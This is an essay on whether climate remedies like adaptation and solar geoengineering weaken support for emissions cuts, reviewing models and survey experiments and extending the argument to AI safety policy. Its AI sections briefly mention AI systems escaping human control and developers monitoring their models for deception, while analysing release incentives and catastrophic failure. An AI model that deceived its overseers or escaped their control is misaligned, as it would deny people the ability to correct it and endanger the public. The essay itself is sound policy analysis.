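# Moral hazard and competing worries in climate policy, and what the evidence says about AI risk framing

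## The fear that one remedy or worry weakens another

In climate policy, "moral hazard" is the fear that other ways of dealing with climate change will weaken support for cutting greenhouse gas emissions. These include building sea walls, removing carbon dioxide from the air, and reflecting sunlight away from the planet. If people believe one of these will protect them, the reasoning goes, they will accept higher emissions. Economists use the term more strictly, for taking more risk because someone else bears the cost. Wagner and Merk (2019), in *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering*, call the climate usage a misnomer and prefer to speak of one remedy "crowding out" another, but the older name is still in use.

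A related fear is that worry about a new danger will weaken worry about an old one, perhaps because people can attend to, or feel troubled by, only so many threats at once.

Both fears now come up in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI). Some critics say that talk of AI catastrophe, including human extinction, distracts from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. Others say that safeguards on AI systems make people content with dangerous development and so weaken support for limiting it. The climate debate is much older than either claim.

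### What each climate response can do

Emissions cuts mean burning less coal, oil and gas, clearing less forest, and releasing less methane and other warming gases. They address the cause of warming, but they act slowly and need the cooperation of most of the world's large economies. So far they have fallen well short of what is needed. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) now regards a breach of 1.5°C of warming, the limit governments set in the Paris Agreement, as unavoidable. On UNEP's most favourable path, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C around the middle of the century. That path requires emissions to fall by 18% by 2030 and 45% by 2035. If every country kept its current pledges in full, emissions would fall by 5 to 8% by 2030 and 11 to 15% by 2035. Policies already in force point to about 2.8°C of warming by 2100, according to a UNEP figure in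 Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026).

Adaptation, such as flood defences and irrigation, reduces the damage from climate change but does not stop the warming. It also has limits. In *Does Geoengineering Present a Moral Hazard?*, the legal scholar Lin (2013) points out that poor populations are the most exposed and the least able to adapt, and that no adaptive measure brings back an extinct species.

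Carbon removal takes carbon dioxide out of the air and stores it in trees and soils or underground. It is the only response that can in principle undo past emissions, but it is hard to do at the scale needed. Reversing each 0.1°C of warming would mean permanently storing about five years' worth of the world's current carbon dioxide emissions, according to PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025). Returning to 1.5°C from a peak of 1.7 or 1.8°C would therefore take ten to fifteen years' worth. Only 12 projects that draw carbon from the air and bury it have succeeded so far, according to Eos' *The World Will Overshoot 1.5°C and Must Now Remove Carbon*. UNEP doubts that even optimistic growth would reverse more than a few tenths of a degree this century, as Argus Media reported in September 2026.

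Solar geoengineering cools the planet by reflecting a little more sunlight, without removing carbon dioxide from the air. The most closely studied method is to put fine particles into the stratosphere, as volcanoes do naturally. In *Albedo Enhancement by Stratospheric Sulfur Injections*, the atmospheric chemist Crutzen (2006) pointed out that the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled the earth's surface by about 0.5°C over the following year. He put the price of a modest programme at $25 to $50 billion a year and expected it to start cooling the climate within about six months.

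The cooling only masks the problem. The Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification* (2025) describes its limits and risks. The oceans would keep turning more acidic because the carbon dioxide would still be there. Rainfall could shift for the worse in some regions, and nobody can say with confidence which. The particles fall out of the air quickly, so someone would have to keep replacing them for decades or perhaps centuries. If the spraying stopped, most of the hidden warming would arrive within a decade or two, too fast for many ecosystems to adjust.

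Older writing often groups carbon removal and solar geoengineering as "geoengineering", but they raise the fear for rather different reasons. Carbon removal lets people imagine that someone will clean up today's emissions later, while solar geoengineering looks quick and cheap now.

### From adaptation to geoengineering

Adaptation is now an ordinary part of climate policy, but it was once unwelcome. In 1992 Al Gore, then a US senator, dismissed it as "a kind of laziness". Richard Klein, a climate specialist at the Stockholm Environment Institute, recalled in Pacific Standard's *Pushing Past the Taboo of Climate Adaptation* that hardly anyone discussed adaptation at the time, because people took it to mean giving up on emissions cuts. In a 2000 passage that Lin quotes, the economists Sally Kane and Jason Shogren described the worry that the prospect of adapting later might lull part of society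 into thinking emissions cuts less necessary. If adaptation then proved more expensive and less effective than people had assumed, society would have given up the better protection for the worse.

The silence had other causes too. Planners lacked the detailed local forecasts they needed, and adaptation looked like giving up.

By 2007 attitudes toward adaptation had changed. "Lifting the Taboo on Adaptation", a *Nature* paper by Roger Pielke Jr., Daniel Sarewitz and two other policy scholars, argued that building resilient societies would do more to secure people's future than cutting emissions alone (ASU News, *Scientists say humans must adapt to global warming*). A year later Gore told *The Economist* that he used to think adaptation subtracted from efforts at prevention but had changed his mind. Pielke welcomed the remark in *Al Gore Comes Around on Adaptation* (2008).

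Lin says the taboo lifted mainly because climate damage had become visible and negotiations over emissions had stalled. Neither reason shows that the original fear was mistaken, as Lin acknowledges. Policymakers kept adaptation off the agenda through the 1990s, so there is little data on how it would have affected emissions cuts, which faltered even without it.

Critics had meanwhile begun to raise the same objection to geoengineering. The idea of geoengineering dated back to at least 1965, when advisers to the US president suggested spreading reflective particles over the oceans, as the political scientist Ina Möller recalls in SRM360's *Different Takes* (2026). In *Geoengineering the Climate*, the physicist Keith (2000) asked whether merely knowing about a cheap and safe method would weaken the political will to cut emissions, a question that has occupied the field since. Keith wrote that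 policy analysts were already arguing over whether public reports should mention geoengineering at all, because some feared that policymakers would take it too seriously and put off emissions cuts.

Keith also saw that a remedy could be worth using and still do this kind of damage. Suppose countries have signed a binding agreement to bring down carbon dioxide, and the coalition behind it is just strong enough to hold. Someone then proposes a temporary sunshade in space to limit the harm during the worst years. The sunshade may well be the right policy, but it is also a moral hazard if it gives wavering governments an excuse to retreat from the agreement.

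The subject stayed on the fringe until Crutzen's 2006 essay, which drew attention because Crutzen had shared a Nobel Prize for work on the ozone layer. Crutzen argued that research on stratospheric particles "should not be tabooed", but insisted that the possibility of using them must not serve to justify inadequate climate policies. Crutzen would have preferred emissions cuts deep enough to make the scheme unnecessary, but called that hope "a pious wish". A researcher in BioEd Online's *Should we flood air with sulphur* immediately objected that people who want nothing done about greenhouse gases "seize on an idea like this".

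Lin later argued that geoengineering was the more dangerous of the two. A technology that cools the planet can look like a complete answer to climate change, while few people would mistake a sea wall for one. It can also appeal to people who already dislike emissions rules. Lin thought geoengineering would probably undermine other climate policy, but based this on analogies with insurance and general findings from psychology. Lin had no direct test of how people respond to geoengineering and expected reliable evidence to be hard to get.

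The argument Keith's analysts were having in 2000 continues in much the same form. In September 2026 UNEP published a report on "overshoot", the period during which warming exceeds 1.5°C. JIRCAS, a Japanese research centre, read it as a call for greater urgency, with carbon removal complementing emissions cuts and never replacing them. But the research institute Climate Analytics complained in *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026) that the report had little to say about phasing out fossil fuels. Others criticised the report for barely discussing solar geoengineering, and SRM360, a website on the subject, quoted one critic's view that such silence has consequences of its own.

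### Five channels

"One thing weakens another" can describe at least five different processes, and it is easy to run them together.

The simplest way one remedy or worry can weaken another is by competing with it for attention. Negotiating sessions, front pages and parliamentary timetables all have limited room. According to a history of the UN talks that Lin cites, adaptation became a convenient topic for shifting the focus elsewhere when India and China came under pressure to reduce their own emissions. Similarly, if a legislature spends its only AI hearing of the year on extinction, it has none left for biased hiring software, even if nobody there has become less worried about bias.

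Competition for worry concerns feelings instead. The underlying idea, which psychologists call the finite pool of worry, is that more worry about one threat leaves less for others. A family afraid of losing its income in a recession might worry less about warming, even if the news covers warming as much as ever. Likewise, a reader frightened that AI systems could escape human control might worry less about AI-written misinformation.

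Risk compensation means taking less care because one feels better protected. The textbook example is a driver who puts on a seat belt and then drives faster. In climate policy, the equivalent is a voter who hears that particles could cool the planet and stops supporting a carbon tax. In AI policy, it is a voter who hears that companies test and monitor their models and stops supporting a cap on development. The evidence from road safety and similar fields is mixed. A review that Lin cites found compensation for some safety measures and none for others. The analogy is also imperfect, because a driver who speeds bears much of the extra danger, whereas one voter's opinion about a carbon tax barely changes that voter's own exposure to climate change.

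Governments and companies can change their own efforts because of what they expect others to do, without feeling any safer. A government that expects its neighbours to pay for carbon removal has a reason to do less itself, even if its ministers are alarmed. A company that expects a state agency to catch dangerous AI models has a reason to spend less on testing its own. Such expectations can also lead to more effort. Keith observed that one country, or a few, could carry out some kinds of geoengineering alone. A government that fears a neighbour will do this might cut emissions more to remove the excuse.

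Institutions can substitute one remedy or worry for another through their rules and budgets, without any change in public opinion. Keith gives the example of biological carbon sinks, such as forests that absorb carbon dioxide. If cheap sinks encourage governments to postpone real emissions cuts, and the sinks later leak, the carbon ends up in the atmosphere anyway. An accounting rule that treats a tonne absorbed as equal to a tonne never emitted is enough to cause this. Something similar could happen in AI policy if a regulator with a fixed staff moved investigators from discrimination complaints to tests for catastrophic risk, or if a law accepted a passed safety test in place of a limit on development.

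Evidence for one of these channels is not evidence for another. Suppose an experimenter gives people an article on solar geoengineering and finds that they support a carbon tax just as much as before. That counts against risk compensation among the public, at least during the experiment. It tells us almost nothing about whether an energy ministry would count future carbon removal towards this decade's target, because no ministry took part and ministries respond to pressures other than newspaper articles. Likewise, if a ministry does substitute removal for cuts, that doesn't show that voters have become less worried. Attention and worry can also change separately, since newspapers may stop covering a subject while their readers still say, when asked, that it worries them as much as ever.

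Evidence from real policy is harder to interpret because several causes may operate at once. If a country's emissions cuts slow after its government embraces carbon removal, the cause might be complacent voters, hopes about what other countries will do, a lenient accounting rule, or a fall in the price of gas.

### The opposite predictions

In every case so far, the second remedy or concern has harmed the first. It might instead raise support for the first, an effect called crowding in.

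Hearing about a remedy may raise support for prevention, an effect called crowding in. One possible reason is risk salience, meaning that the remedy makes the danger more vivid. Someone who learns that the town council is planning a sea wall may conclude that flooding is a real prospect nearby and want emissions cut. Someone who learns that an AI company employs people to watch for deception by its own models may conclude that the danger is serious and want stricter limits. Crowding in might also occur because a person dislikes the idea of particles in the stratosphere so much that emissions cuts look better by comparison.

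In *Green Moral Hazards*, Wagner and Zizzamia (2021) discuss "inverse moral hazards" and urge opponents of solar geoengineering to use the subject to draw more attention to climate change itself. This advice concerns what campaigners could do and does not establish how the public reacts without such campaigning.

Lin doubted that geoengineering would shock anyone into action. Lin argued that people have known for years that they may have to adapt to flooded coasts and fiercer weather, and no rush to cut emissions has followed. But Lin had already conceded that nobody can tell from the history of adaptation whether it undermined emissions cuts, because nobody knows how large the cuts would have been without it. For the same reason, Lin cannot conclude from that history that adaptation failed to encourage them.

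Crowding in and crowding out can also occur together, in different people. If a tenth of an article's readers relax and another tenth become alarmed, average support for emissions cuts may not change, even though the article has changed the minds of a fifth of them.

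## When a second remedy should reduce the first, and when it does harm

If a second remedy removes part of the danger, it can be sensible to spend somewhat less on the first. Doing so causes harm when people cut back by more than the remedy justifies, or when others suffer the consequences. Most people who write about geoengineering treat any fall in support for emissions cuts as a bad thing, and the term "moral hazard" doesn't distinguish the sensible cases from the harmful ones.

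### Why "moral hazard" is a poor fit

The term "moral hazard" comes from insurance. A shopkeeper insured against theft may leave the door unlocked. Lin explains that this happens only if the shopkeeper responds to incentives, has some control over the risk, and regards the payout as making up for the loss. The effect should be weaker where money can't make up for the loss, and Lin says this is why some studies of car insurance find only small effects on driving. Insurers never agreed on what the term meant. Jebari, Táíwò and colleagues (2021), in *From moral hazard to risk-response feedback*, quote a commentator who complained in 1885 that it involved "rather a jumble of ideas than a definite perception".

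Insurance has two parties with different interests, but with geoengineering it is hard to say who they are. Lin casts the government body that approves the technology as the insurer and voters or policymakers as the insured, but concedes that these groups overlap. Wagner and Zizzamia think "risk compensation" is usually the better term because the same person makes both decisions, as when someone uses a condom and then takes more sexual risks. Wagner and Merk liken the problem to a lack of self-control. Reynolds (2019), in *Solar Geoengineering and Emissions Abatement*, considers both moral hazard and risk compensation imperfect analogies.

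Still, the insurance sense of moral hazard partly applies. Wagner and Zizzamia acknowledge that a government deciding whether to provide or publicise a technology is in a position somewhat like an insurer's. Today's voters can also cut emissions less and leave other people to live with the result. Peeters (2025) argues in *Doubling down on emissions reductions* that relying on adaptation, carbon removal and solar geoengineering moves risk in this way, from today's affluent decision-makers to poor and future people.

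Moral hazard and risk compensation explain why people take more risk, but not whether doing so is a mistake. To judge that, we need to distinguish rational from mistaken substitution. Rational substitution means reducing one remedy by no more than the second remedy justifies, counting everyone's costs. Mistaken substitution means reducing it by more, usually because people overrate the second remedy.

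Seat belts can lead to either a sensible reduction in caution or a harmful one. Wagner's *Geoengineering* points out that driving faster has advantages, so a driver whose belt makes speed less dangerous may sensibly go a little faster. But a driver who thinks the belt makes any crash survivable will go much too fast.

### A worked example

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. Let *m* be the share of its emissions that a society cuts, and let *s* be the share of the remaining climate damage that a second remedy prevents. The society's total cost is

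50*m*² + 100(1 − *s*)(1 − *m*).

The first term is the cost of cutting emissions. It rises with the square of *m* because a society makes the cheap cuts first. The second term is climate damage, which would be 100 if the society cut nothing and had no second remedy. The second remedy is free and has no side effects.

At any *m*, cutting slightly more costs 100*m* per unit and prevents damage of 100(1 − *s*) per unit. The total is therefore lowest where the two are equal, at *m* = 1 − *s*. Without the remedy, the society should cut all its emissions, at a cost of 50. If the remedy prevents a fifth of the damage, it should cut only 80%. It then spends 32 on cuts and suffers 16 in damage, for a total of 48.

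But people act on what they believe. If they think the remedy prevents a share *s′*, they will choose *m* = 1 − *s′*, while the damage they suffer still depends on the true *s*. The remedy in this table always prevents 20% of the damage:

| Share people believe the remedy prevents | Emissions cut | Cost of cuts | Climate damage | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy exists | 100% | 50 | 0 | 50 |
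| 20% (correct) | 80% | 32 | 16 | 48 |
| 30% | 70% | 24.5 | 24 | 48.5 |
| 40% | 60% | 18 | 32 | 50 |
| 50% | 50% | 12.5 | 40 | 52.5 |

Putting *m* = 1 − *s′* into the cost formula gives a total of 50 + 50*s′*² − 100*ss′*. This exceeds 50, the cost with no remedy, when *s′* is greater than 2*s*. So in this model the remedy does net harm once people believe it is more than twice as effective as it really is. A different cost formula would give a different threshold. Small misjudgements matter little in this model. For example, a society that believed the remedy prevented 25% of the damage would have a total cost only about 0.1 higher than one that knew the truth.

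Suppose instead that the society adopted the remedy but still cut emissions by the same amount. It would pay 50, as before, so the whole saving of 2 comes from cutting less. Less support for emissions cuts is therefore not by itself an error. If an experimenter finds that reading about solar geoengineering makes people less keen on a carbon tax, we cannot call the change a mistake without knowing how well they think geoengineering works and how well it really works.

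In *Ethical aspects of the mitigation obstruction argument against climate engineering research*, the philosopher Morrow (2014) reached a similar view without a formal model. An effective enough remedy might justify somewhat smaller emissions cuts, but a large or badly planned reduction in those cuts could leave the world worse off than if nobody had done the research. In the table, a belief of 20% leads to a justified reduction. Beliefs between 20% and 40% waste part of the remedy's benefit but still leave society ahead. Above 40%, society would have been better off never hearing of the remedy. Morrow thought it hard to know in advance whether research would lead to the worse outcome, and therefore recommended precautions.

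Lin fears an extreme case of mistaken substitution, in which people believe geoengineering is complete insurance against climate change. In the model, people who believed this would cut no emissions and pay 80.

### How well the example fits climate policy

Much larger economic models give the same basic result. *Solar geoengineering, delay, and addiction* (Clark, 2025) reviews models that calculate the cheapest way to meet a temperature target or the policy with the greatest overall benefit. Adding solar geoengineering to these models slows the emissions cuts they recommend. The economist William Nordhaus observed in 1993 that geoengineering could reduce both climate damage and spending on emissions cuts, and a 2018 study found that it led to higher emissions but lower temperatures.

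Reynolds (2015), in *A Critical Examination of the Climate Engineering Moral Hazard and Risk Compensation Concern*, concluded that if the goal is to minimise climate risk, the prospect of fewer emissions cuts is no reason to restrict geoengineering research. Reynolds added that geoengineering could in theory lead to more cuts through an income effect, because people spared some climate damage would have more money to spend on cutting emissions.

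This seems to conflict with official statements. In 2021 a committee of the US National Academies said that solar geoengineering does not lessen the urgency of emissions cuts, and many other reports say much the same. Clark's explanation is that "substitute" has two meanings. Almost everyone agrees that solar geoengineering should not completely replace the move away from fossil fuels, but people disagree about whether it should slow that move, and using "substitute" for both hides the disagreement.

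Clark thinks it should not, and compares solar geoengineering to opioids. The longer a patient with a bad back keeps lifting heavy loads, the worse the injury gets and the more painkiller it takes to hide it. Slower cuts now leave later generations with more carbon dioxide in the air and a greater need to keep the cooling going. The worked example cannot capture this because it has only one period and one budget. When people judge the remedy correctly, spending on cuts falls by 18 and climate damage rises by 16. The net saving of 2 makes this a fair trade if the same people receive the 18 and suffer the 16, but it is a weak defence if today's taxpayers keep the money and the next century's farmers bear the damage.

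The example also starts from a society that cuts emissions by the ideal amount, which no society does. A contributor to *Solar Climate Intervention*, a forum in *Issues in Science and Technology*, noted that the usual moral hazard argument likewise assumes decision-makers choose the best mix of policies.

Suppose instead that a government counts only 40 of every 100 units of damage, because the rest falls on foreigners and later generations. Without the remedy, it cuts emissions by 40%, and the true total cost is 68. With the remedy, it judges the effect correctly and reduces its cuts to 32%. That reduction is a mistake from everyone else's point of view, because the best level with the remedy is still 80%. The total cost still falls to about 59.5, though it would have fallen to 56 if the government had held its cuts at 40%. Crowding out wastes some of the remedy's benefit, but most of it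 remains because a government that was doing little to begin with has less to give up. Even if the government wrongly believed that the remedy prevented half the damage, the total cost would be 66, still slightly lower than with no remedy.

Another assumption is that the remedy prevents a fixed *share* of the damage. The pseudonymous blogger kbog (2021), in *Defusing the mitigation obstruction argument against geoengineering and carbon dioxide removal*, argues that real remedies are more likely to offset a fixed amount, set by industrial and environmental limits. Suppose the world can offset an amount equal to 60% of its current emissions, and then cuts those emissions by one percentage point. The part that isn't offset falls from 40% to 39%, the same one-point drop as without the remedy. On this view, a second remedy doesn't make the next cut less valuable while there is still damage left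 to prevent. The argument seems strongest for carbon removal, whose capacity depends on how many plants and forests there are. kbog concedes that a tenth of a degree matters more at 4°C of warming than at 2°C, so any remedy that cools the planet makes the next cut somewhat less valuable. But building wind farms has the same effect, and hardly anyone calls that a moral hazard.

Jebari and colleagues would abandon the moral hazard framing. An insurer can do little except set the price and terms of a policy, whereas a government can build a sea wall and tax carbon at the same time. If the wall makes people complacent, the tax can make up for it. Showing that a remedy crowds out emissions cuts therefore doesn't settle whether to use it, and they would rather compare whole packages of policies. They also suspect, though they offer no direct evidence, that talk of moral hazard encourages the substitution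 it warns against by making it look like an available choice. Their point about packages is sound, but a government that could do both won't necessarily do so.

### The dangerous valley

In AI safety, a version of this problem can arise without anyone making a mistake. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) call it the "dangerous valley" in *Safeguarding the safeguards*. Alignment work, which aims to make AI systems act as their developers intend, can make a system safe enough for its developer to want to release it, but not safe enough for the release to be good for society.

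Guest and colleagues give no figures, but an invented example shows the logic. A developer would gain 10 by releasing a system, and nobody else would gain. A disaster would cost society 1,000, of which the developer would bear 100. If the chance of disaster is 20%, the developer expects to lose 20 in order to gain 10, so it doesn't release the system. Safety work then reduces the chance to 5%. The developer now expects to lose only 5, so it releases the system. Society expects to lose 50 in return for the developer's gain of 10, which leaves it 40 worse off than if the system had not been released, even though the system is four times safer.

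With these numbers, the developer will release any system whose chance of disaster is below 10%, while society should want a release only below 1%. The valley is the range between 1% and 10%. More safety work can get society out of it by bringing the chance below 1%. At 0.5%, for example, the expected loss is 5 and the release is worthwhile.

Guest and colleagues describe this as risk compensation and cite Reynolds's article on climate engineering for the general idea, so the AI argument borrows directly from the climate one. But the example is closer to moral hazard in the insurer's sense than most of the climate examples are, because other people bear 900 of the 1,000. The developer has judged the danger correctly, and Guest and colleagues treat a false sense of security, in which people think a system is safer than it is, as a separate problem.

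The valley exists because the developer receives all the benefit and only a tenth of the harm. If customers gained 90 from the release, the total benefit would be 100, society's threshold would rise to 10%, and the valley would disappear. Guest and colleagues suggest narrowing the gap with a "windfall clause", under which developers share out very large profits, or with licences that let a regulator block a release. They also suggest making it harder for reckless groups to obtain powerful chips or steal finished models, so that fewer people could take society into the valley on their own.

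In workers' compensation insurance, employers with bad safety records pay higher premiums. Lin reports that researchers credit this pricing with keeping injury rates from rising when coverage expands.

In the climate example, the government that counted only part of the damage still left everyone better off when it judged the remedy correctly. The developer does not leave everyone better off, even when it judges correctly, because it cannot release 5% of a system. When a decision is all-or-nothing, a modest improvement in safety can lead someone to make a much more dangerous choice. The same is true of Keith's example of a climate treaty with barely enough support, where a small loss of will could make the whole agreement fail.

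Nobody knows whether real developers are in such a valley. A developer can be in one only if it would have held back a more dangerous system. If competition or overconfidence would have led it to release the system even at a 20% chance of disaster, reducing the chance to 5% lowers society's expected loss from 200 to 50, and the safety work only helps. Guest and colleagues think policymakers can manage the problem, and still regard alignment work as extremely valuable.

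### Do safeguards only make the eventual failure worse?

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) go much further in *AI Safety*. They present, as a puzzle, an argument that AI safety measures do harm even without selfish developers or mistaken beliefs.

They begin with a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will not stop her falling, but it will help her climb higher first, and so turn a few broken bones into a fatal accident. Her friend should refuse. The AI version has four premises:

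1. A serious safety failure will happen. (Cappelen and colleagues suggest counting an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. With safety measures, we should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. We should not do what we expect to make things worse.

If all four are true, we should not make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues do not extend this conclusion to safety measures in general, since sterilising a scalpel, for example, doesn't make scalpels more dangerous over time.

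The conclusion that safeguards do harm depends mostly on the assumption that failure is certain. Suppose an AI without safeguards fails early and does 10 units of damage, while one with safeguards would do 100 if it failed later. The safeguards add 90 units of damage if the later failure is certain, but they reduce the expected damage if its chance is below 10%.

Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt "optimism", their name for the reply that failure can be avoided. Safety depends on fallible people and devices, which limits how reliable it can become. Each step towards perfection is harder than the last, whereas causing damage takes no precision. And if people use powerful AI to defend against powerful AI, disaster follows if the defence falls behind even briefly.

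The limit on reliability is the most serious of these. If the chance of failure stays at 1% a year, failure is certain eventually. If it starts at 1% and shrinks by a twentieth every year, there is about an 82% chance that failure never happens. If the yearly risk could not fall below some level, failure would again be certain eventually. But if that level were one in 10,000, failure would take 10,000 years on average, and it is hard to believe that such a long delay would be worse than an early disaster.

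Another reply is to limit the damage a failure can do. If defences improve along with AI, a later failure need not be worse. There may also be a limit to how bad a failure can get. Once a failure would kill everyone, delaying it cannot make it deadlier, so the case against safeguards no longer holds. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt there is such a limit, because an AI might do things worse than killing everyone.

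The reply they call "holism" is that other things matter besides the first failure. Before it fails, AI might do enough good to outweigh the harm of a worse failure, or a serious failure might teach people enough to prevent others. But if a small early accident would have taught people just as much, that is a reason to let it happen.

Cappelen and colleagues think all these replies face serious difficulties. But their argument leaves out the option of talking the climber down. The premise that safety measures make AI more powerful before it fails is plausible for measures that let development continue, such as better training or monitoring, but not for a cap on how powerful AI systems may become. Someone who accepted every premise would therefore have a strong reason to support a cap, and a much weaker one to leave AI systems unsafe.

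## Experiments on adaptation and support for emissions cuts

Researchers have tested in experiments whether hearing about adaptation makes people complacent. They give some people a text about adaptation and others a different text or none, then ask everyone how much they support emissions cuts, which climate researchers call "mitigation". The researchers assign people to these groups at random, so a clear difference in the answers probably comes from the text. Risk compensation predicts that reading about adaptation will lower support for emissions cuts, while risk salience predicts that it will increase support.

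*Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?* (2015), by Carrico, Truelove and colleagues, tested these competing predictions with a news article about an irrigation technology. Everyone read about the same technology, but one version of the article presented it as a way to improve efficiency, another as a way to reduce emissions, and a third as a way to make farming less vulnerable to drought.

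Carrico and colleagues found no evidence that the drought version reduced concern about climate change or support for emissions cuts. It seemed to have the opposite effect on political moderates, who rated climate change a higher political priority and were more supportive of subsidising the technology than moderates who read either of the other versions. Liberals and conservatives showed no such difference.

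A likely explanation is that moderates' views were the most open to change. Many liberals already treat climate change as a priority, many conservatives distrust news about it, and both tend to interpret a new article through their existing views. But the result may also be due to chance, which sometimes produces a difference when researchers compare several groups on several questions. The difference did not reappear in Carrico and colleagues' second experiment, which was about reducing the demand for air conditioning in public buildings.

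The subsidy result would be weak evidence about crowding in even if it were solid, because it measures support for adaptation. People who had just read that a technology protects farms from drought wanted to subsidise that technology. The priority rating is better evidence for risk salience, but it comes from one political group in one experiment.

Researchers often cite Carrico's study alongside others, but the studies gave people different information. Some, including Carrico's, described adaptation as a solution, while others told people what living with climate change would cost them or what damage it would do where they live. Only a description of a solution gives people a reason to feel safer, so only that kind of message tests risk compensation. If people want deeper emissions cuts after hearing about floods or rising bills, that doesn't show that adaptation measures such as sea walls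 carry no moral hazard.

### Adaptation as a solution

It is hard to discuss adapting to climate change without mentioning its dangers. In *Considering local adaptation increases willingness to mitigate*, Evans, Milfont and Lawrence (2014) asked some survey participants how their area could adapt to rising seas before asking them about emissions. Other participants were not asked the adaptation questions. Those who had considered adaptation were more willing to reduce their own emissions, for instance by flying less, whether or not they were convinced that climate change was real. Evans and colleagues were less sure about support for emissions cuts in general, which they said "may" have risen too.

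This looks like crowding in, but the adaptation questions also reminded people that the sea was rising, and that reminder may have had more effect than the thought of flood defences.

Howell, Capstick and Whitmarsh dealt with this problem in *Impacts of adaptation and responsibility framings on attitudes towards climate change mitigation* (2016) by giving everyone the same warning. The 800 participants, recruited in the UK in the summer of 2014, all read that humans are the main cause of climate change and that the country faces worse storms, heatwaves, droughts and flooding. Half then read about adaptation and half about emissions cuts. Within each half, some texts described what individuals could do and others what the government could do.

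Howell and colleagues then measured six things, including willingness to cut one's own emissions and support for policies such as higher fuel taxes. One scale tested directly for moral hazard by asking whether people would be less concerned about emissions cuts if the government took steps to adapt. On average, the adaptation and emissions texts produced no significant difference on any of the six measures, meaning that any differences could have been due to chance.

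The averages combined two groups that responded differently, though. Among people who had said beforehand that they weren't very worried about climate change, the adaptation text was associated with stronger belief in climate change, more willingness to act and more support for emissions policies. Among people who were already worried, the emissions text tended to do better. These differences were small compared with the effect of people's initial worry.

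Howell and colleagues suggest that unworried people resist the whole message because they dislike the regulation and lifestyle changes that emissions cuts imply. Emissions cuts by the government put them off more than any other combination. If that explanation is right, the adaptation text may have done better with these readers only because the emissions text annoyed them. Everyone in the study read about either adaptation or emissions cuts, so we can't tell whether the adaptation text raised unworried readers' support or the emissions text lowered it. Nor can we tell whether the adaptation text made worried readers less supportive than they would have been with no text.

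A more recent experiment did include people who received no message. Byfuglien, Kvakkestad and Innocenti (2025), in *Mitigation and adaptation in agriculture*, studied 513 Norwegian vegetable and potato farmers. The experiment concerned cover crops, which farmers plant alongside or after the main crop. Cover crops store carbon in the soil and protect it from erosion, so a video can truthfully present them as either mitigation or adaptation.

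Byfuglien and colleagues showed one group of farmers a 90-second video about agriculture's contribution to climate change and how cover crops could reduce it. A second group watched a video about the threat that climate change poses to farming and how cover crops could make their own farms more resilient. A third group saw no video. The researchers then asked the farmers how much they supported a national agreement to cut agricultural emissions, on a scale from 1 to 7. The main analysis included the 369 farmers whose answers were complete enough. Months later, the researchers checked official records to see who had applied for a subsidy for planting cover crops.

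| | No video | Emissions video | Adaptation video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average support before the video | 4.5 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Average support afterwards | 4.47 | 4.80 | 4.92 |
| Share in favour afterwards (5 or higher) | 54% | 66% | 75% |
| Share who applied for the subsidy | 15.4% | 16.8% | 15.6% |

The experiment is fairly good evidence that the adaptation video did not seriously harm support for emissions cuts, but weak evidence that it helped. The gap between 54% and 75% looks like strong crowding in, and Byfuglien and colleagues read it as partial support for risk salience. They also found that the video made farmers more concerned about local effects of climate change. But most of the apparent effect may have existed before the video. As the top row shows, farmers assigned to watch it already supported the agreement about 0.3 points more than farmers assigned to no video, and afterwards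 the difference was 0.45 points. This comparison is rough because slightly different numbers of farmers answered the two questions. On the same rough comparison, the emissions video raised support at least as much.

Neither video had any visible effect on what farmers did. About half said they intended to plant cover crops that year, but only 16% applied for the subsidy. With around 170 farmers in each group, the study could have missed a change of several percentage points. And because cover crops serve both adaptation and emissions cuts, the applications couldn't have shown one replacing the other.

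Other results are similarly mixed. Byfuglien and colleagues describe five experiments that Urban and colleagues ran in four countries. In two of the experiments, attitudes to emissions cuts improved when people thought about adaptation first.

One study, *The Roles of Mental Construal Level Theory* (Jia, Tian and Liu, 2021), does report risk compensation. It included three experiments with a total of 1,500 university students in Chongqing, China. In the first, 600 students read articles that presented new green technologies as ways to prevent climate change, as ways to adapt to it, or without mentioning climate change. The students perceived less climate risk after reading the articles, and Jia and colleagues concluded that learning about green technology had reassured them.

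This finding is hard to rely on. Scores fell by an average of 2.42 points among students who read nothing about climate change, slightly more than the 2.23 points among those who read about adaptation, so the mention of adaptation didn't cause the fall. No group read about something other than technology, so the students may simply have answered differently the second time they took the survey. The paper also reports average scores as high as 5.73 for a question about feeling reassured, on a scale described as running from 1 to 5.

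There is some observational evidence for crowding out. Jia and colleagues cite work by the psychologist Elke Weber showing that American farmers who had already changed their crops or tillage in response to climate change were less supportive of government action to curb it. This could be because adapting made them complacent, or because farmers who dislike government intervention prefer to look after themselves.

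### The cost of living with climate change

*Exploring the Adaptation-mitigation Relationship* (Greenhill, Dolšak and Prakash, 2018) tested whether information about the cost of adaptation affects support for emissions cuts. Participants, 2,000 people in the United States, read a made-up newspaper article about a proposal to raise the petrol tax. The control group read that failing to slow climate change could lead to an "environmental catastrophe". The other three groups read that failing to slow it would raise household costs.

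In *Don't be afraid to talk about the costs* (2018), an article for general readers, the same researchers give these estimates of support for the tax:

| What people read about the cost of inaction | Support for the petrol tax |
|---|---|
| An environmental catastrophe | 10.1% |
| Higher electricity bills, with no figure | 14.9% |
| Electricity bills $500 a year higher | 16.6% |
| Higher electricity and food bills, with no figure | 13.7% |

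All three cost messages drew more support than the warning of catastrophe, by 3.6 to 6.5 percentage points. Greenhill and colleagues add that the effect grew when the cost was more specific. If the groups were about the same size, with roughly 500 people in each, the $500 message's lead over the catastrophe message is probably not due to chance. But chance could easily produce gaps of two or three points, like those among the three cost messages. Adding food bills to electricity bills went with lower support, which is odd if vivid costs are what matter.

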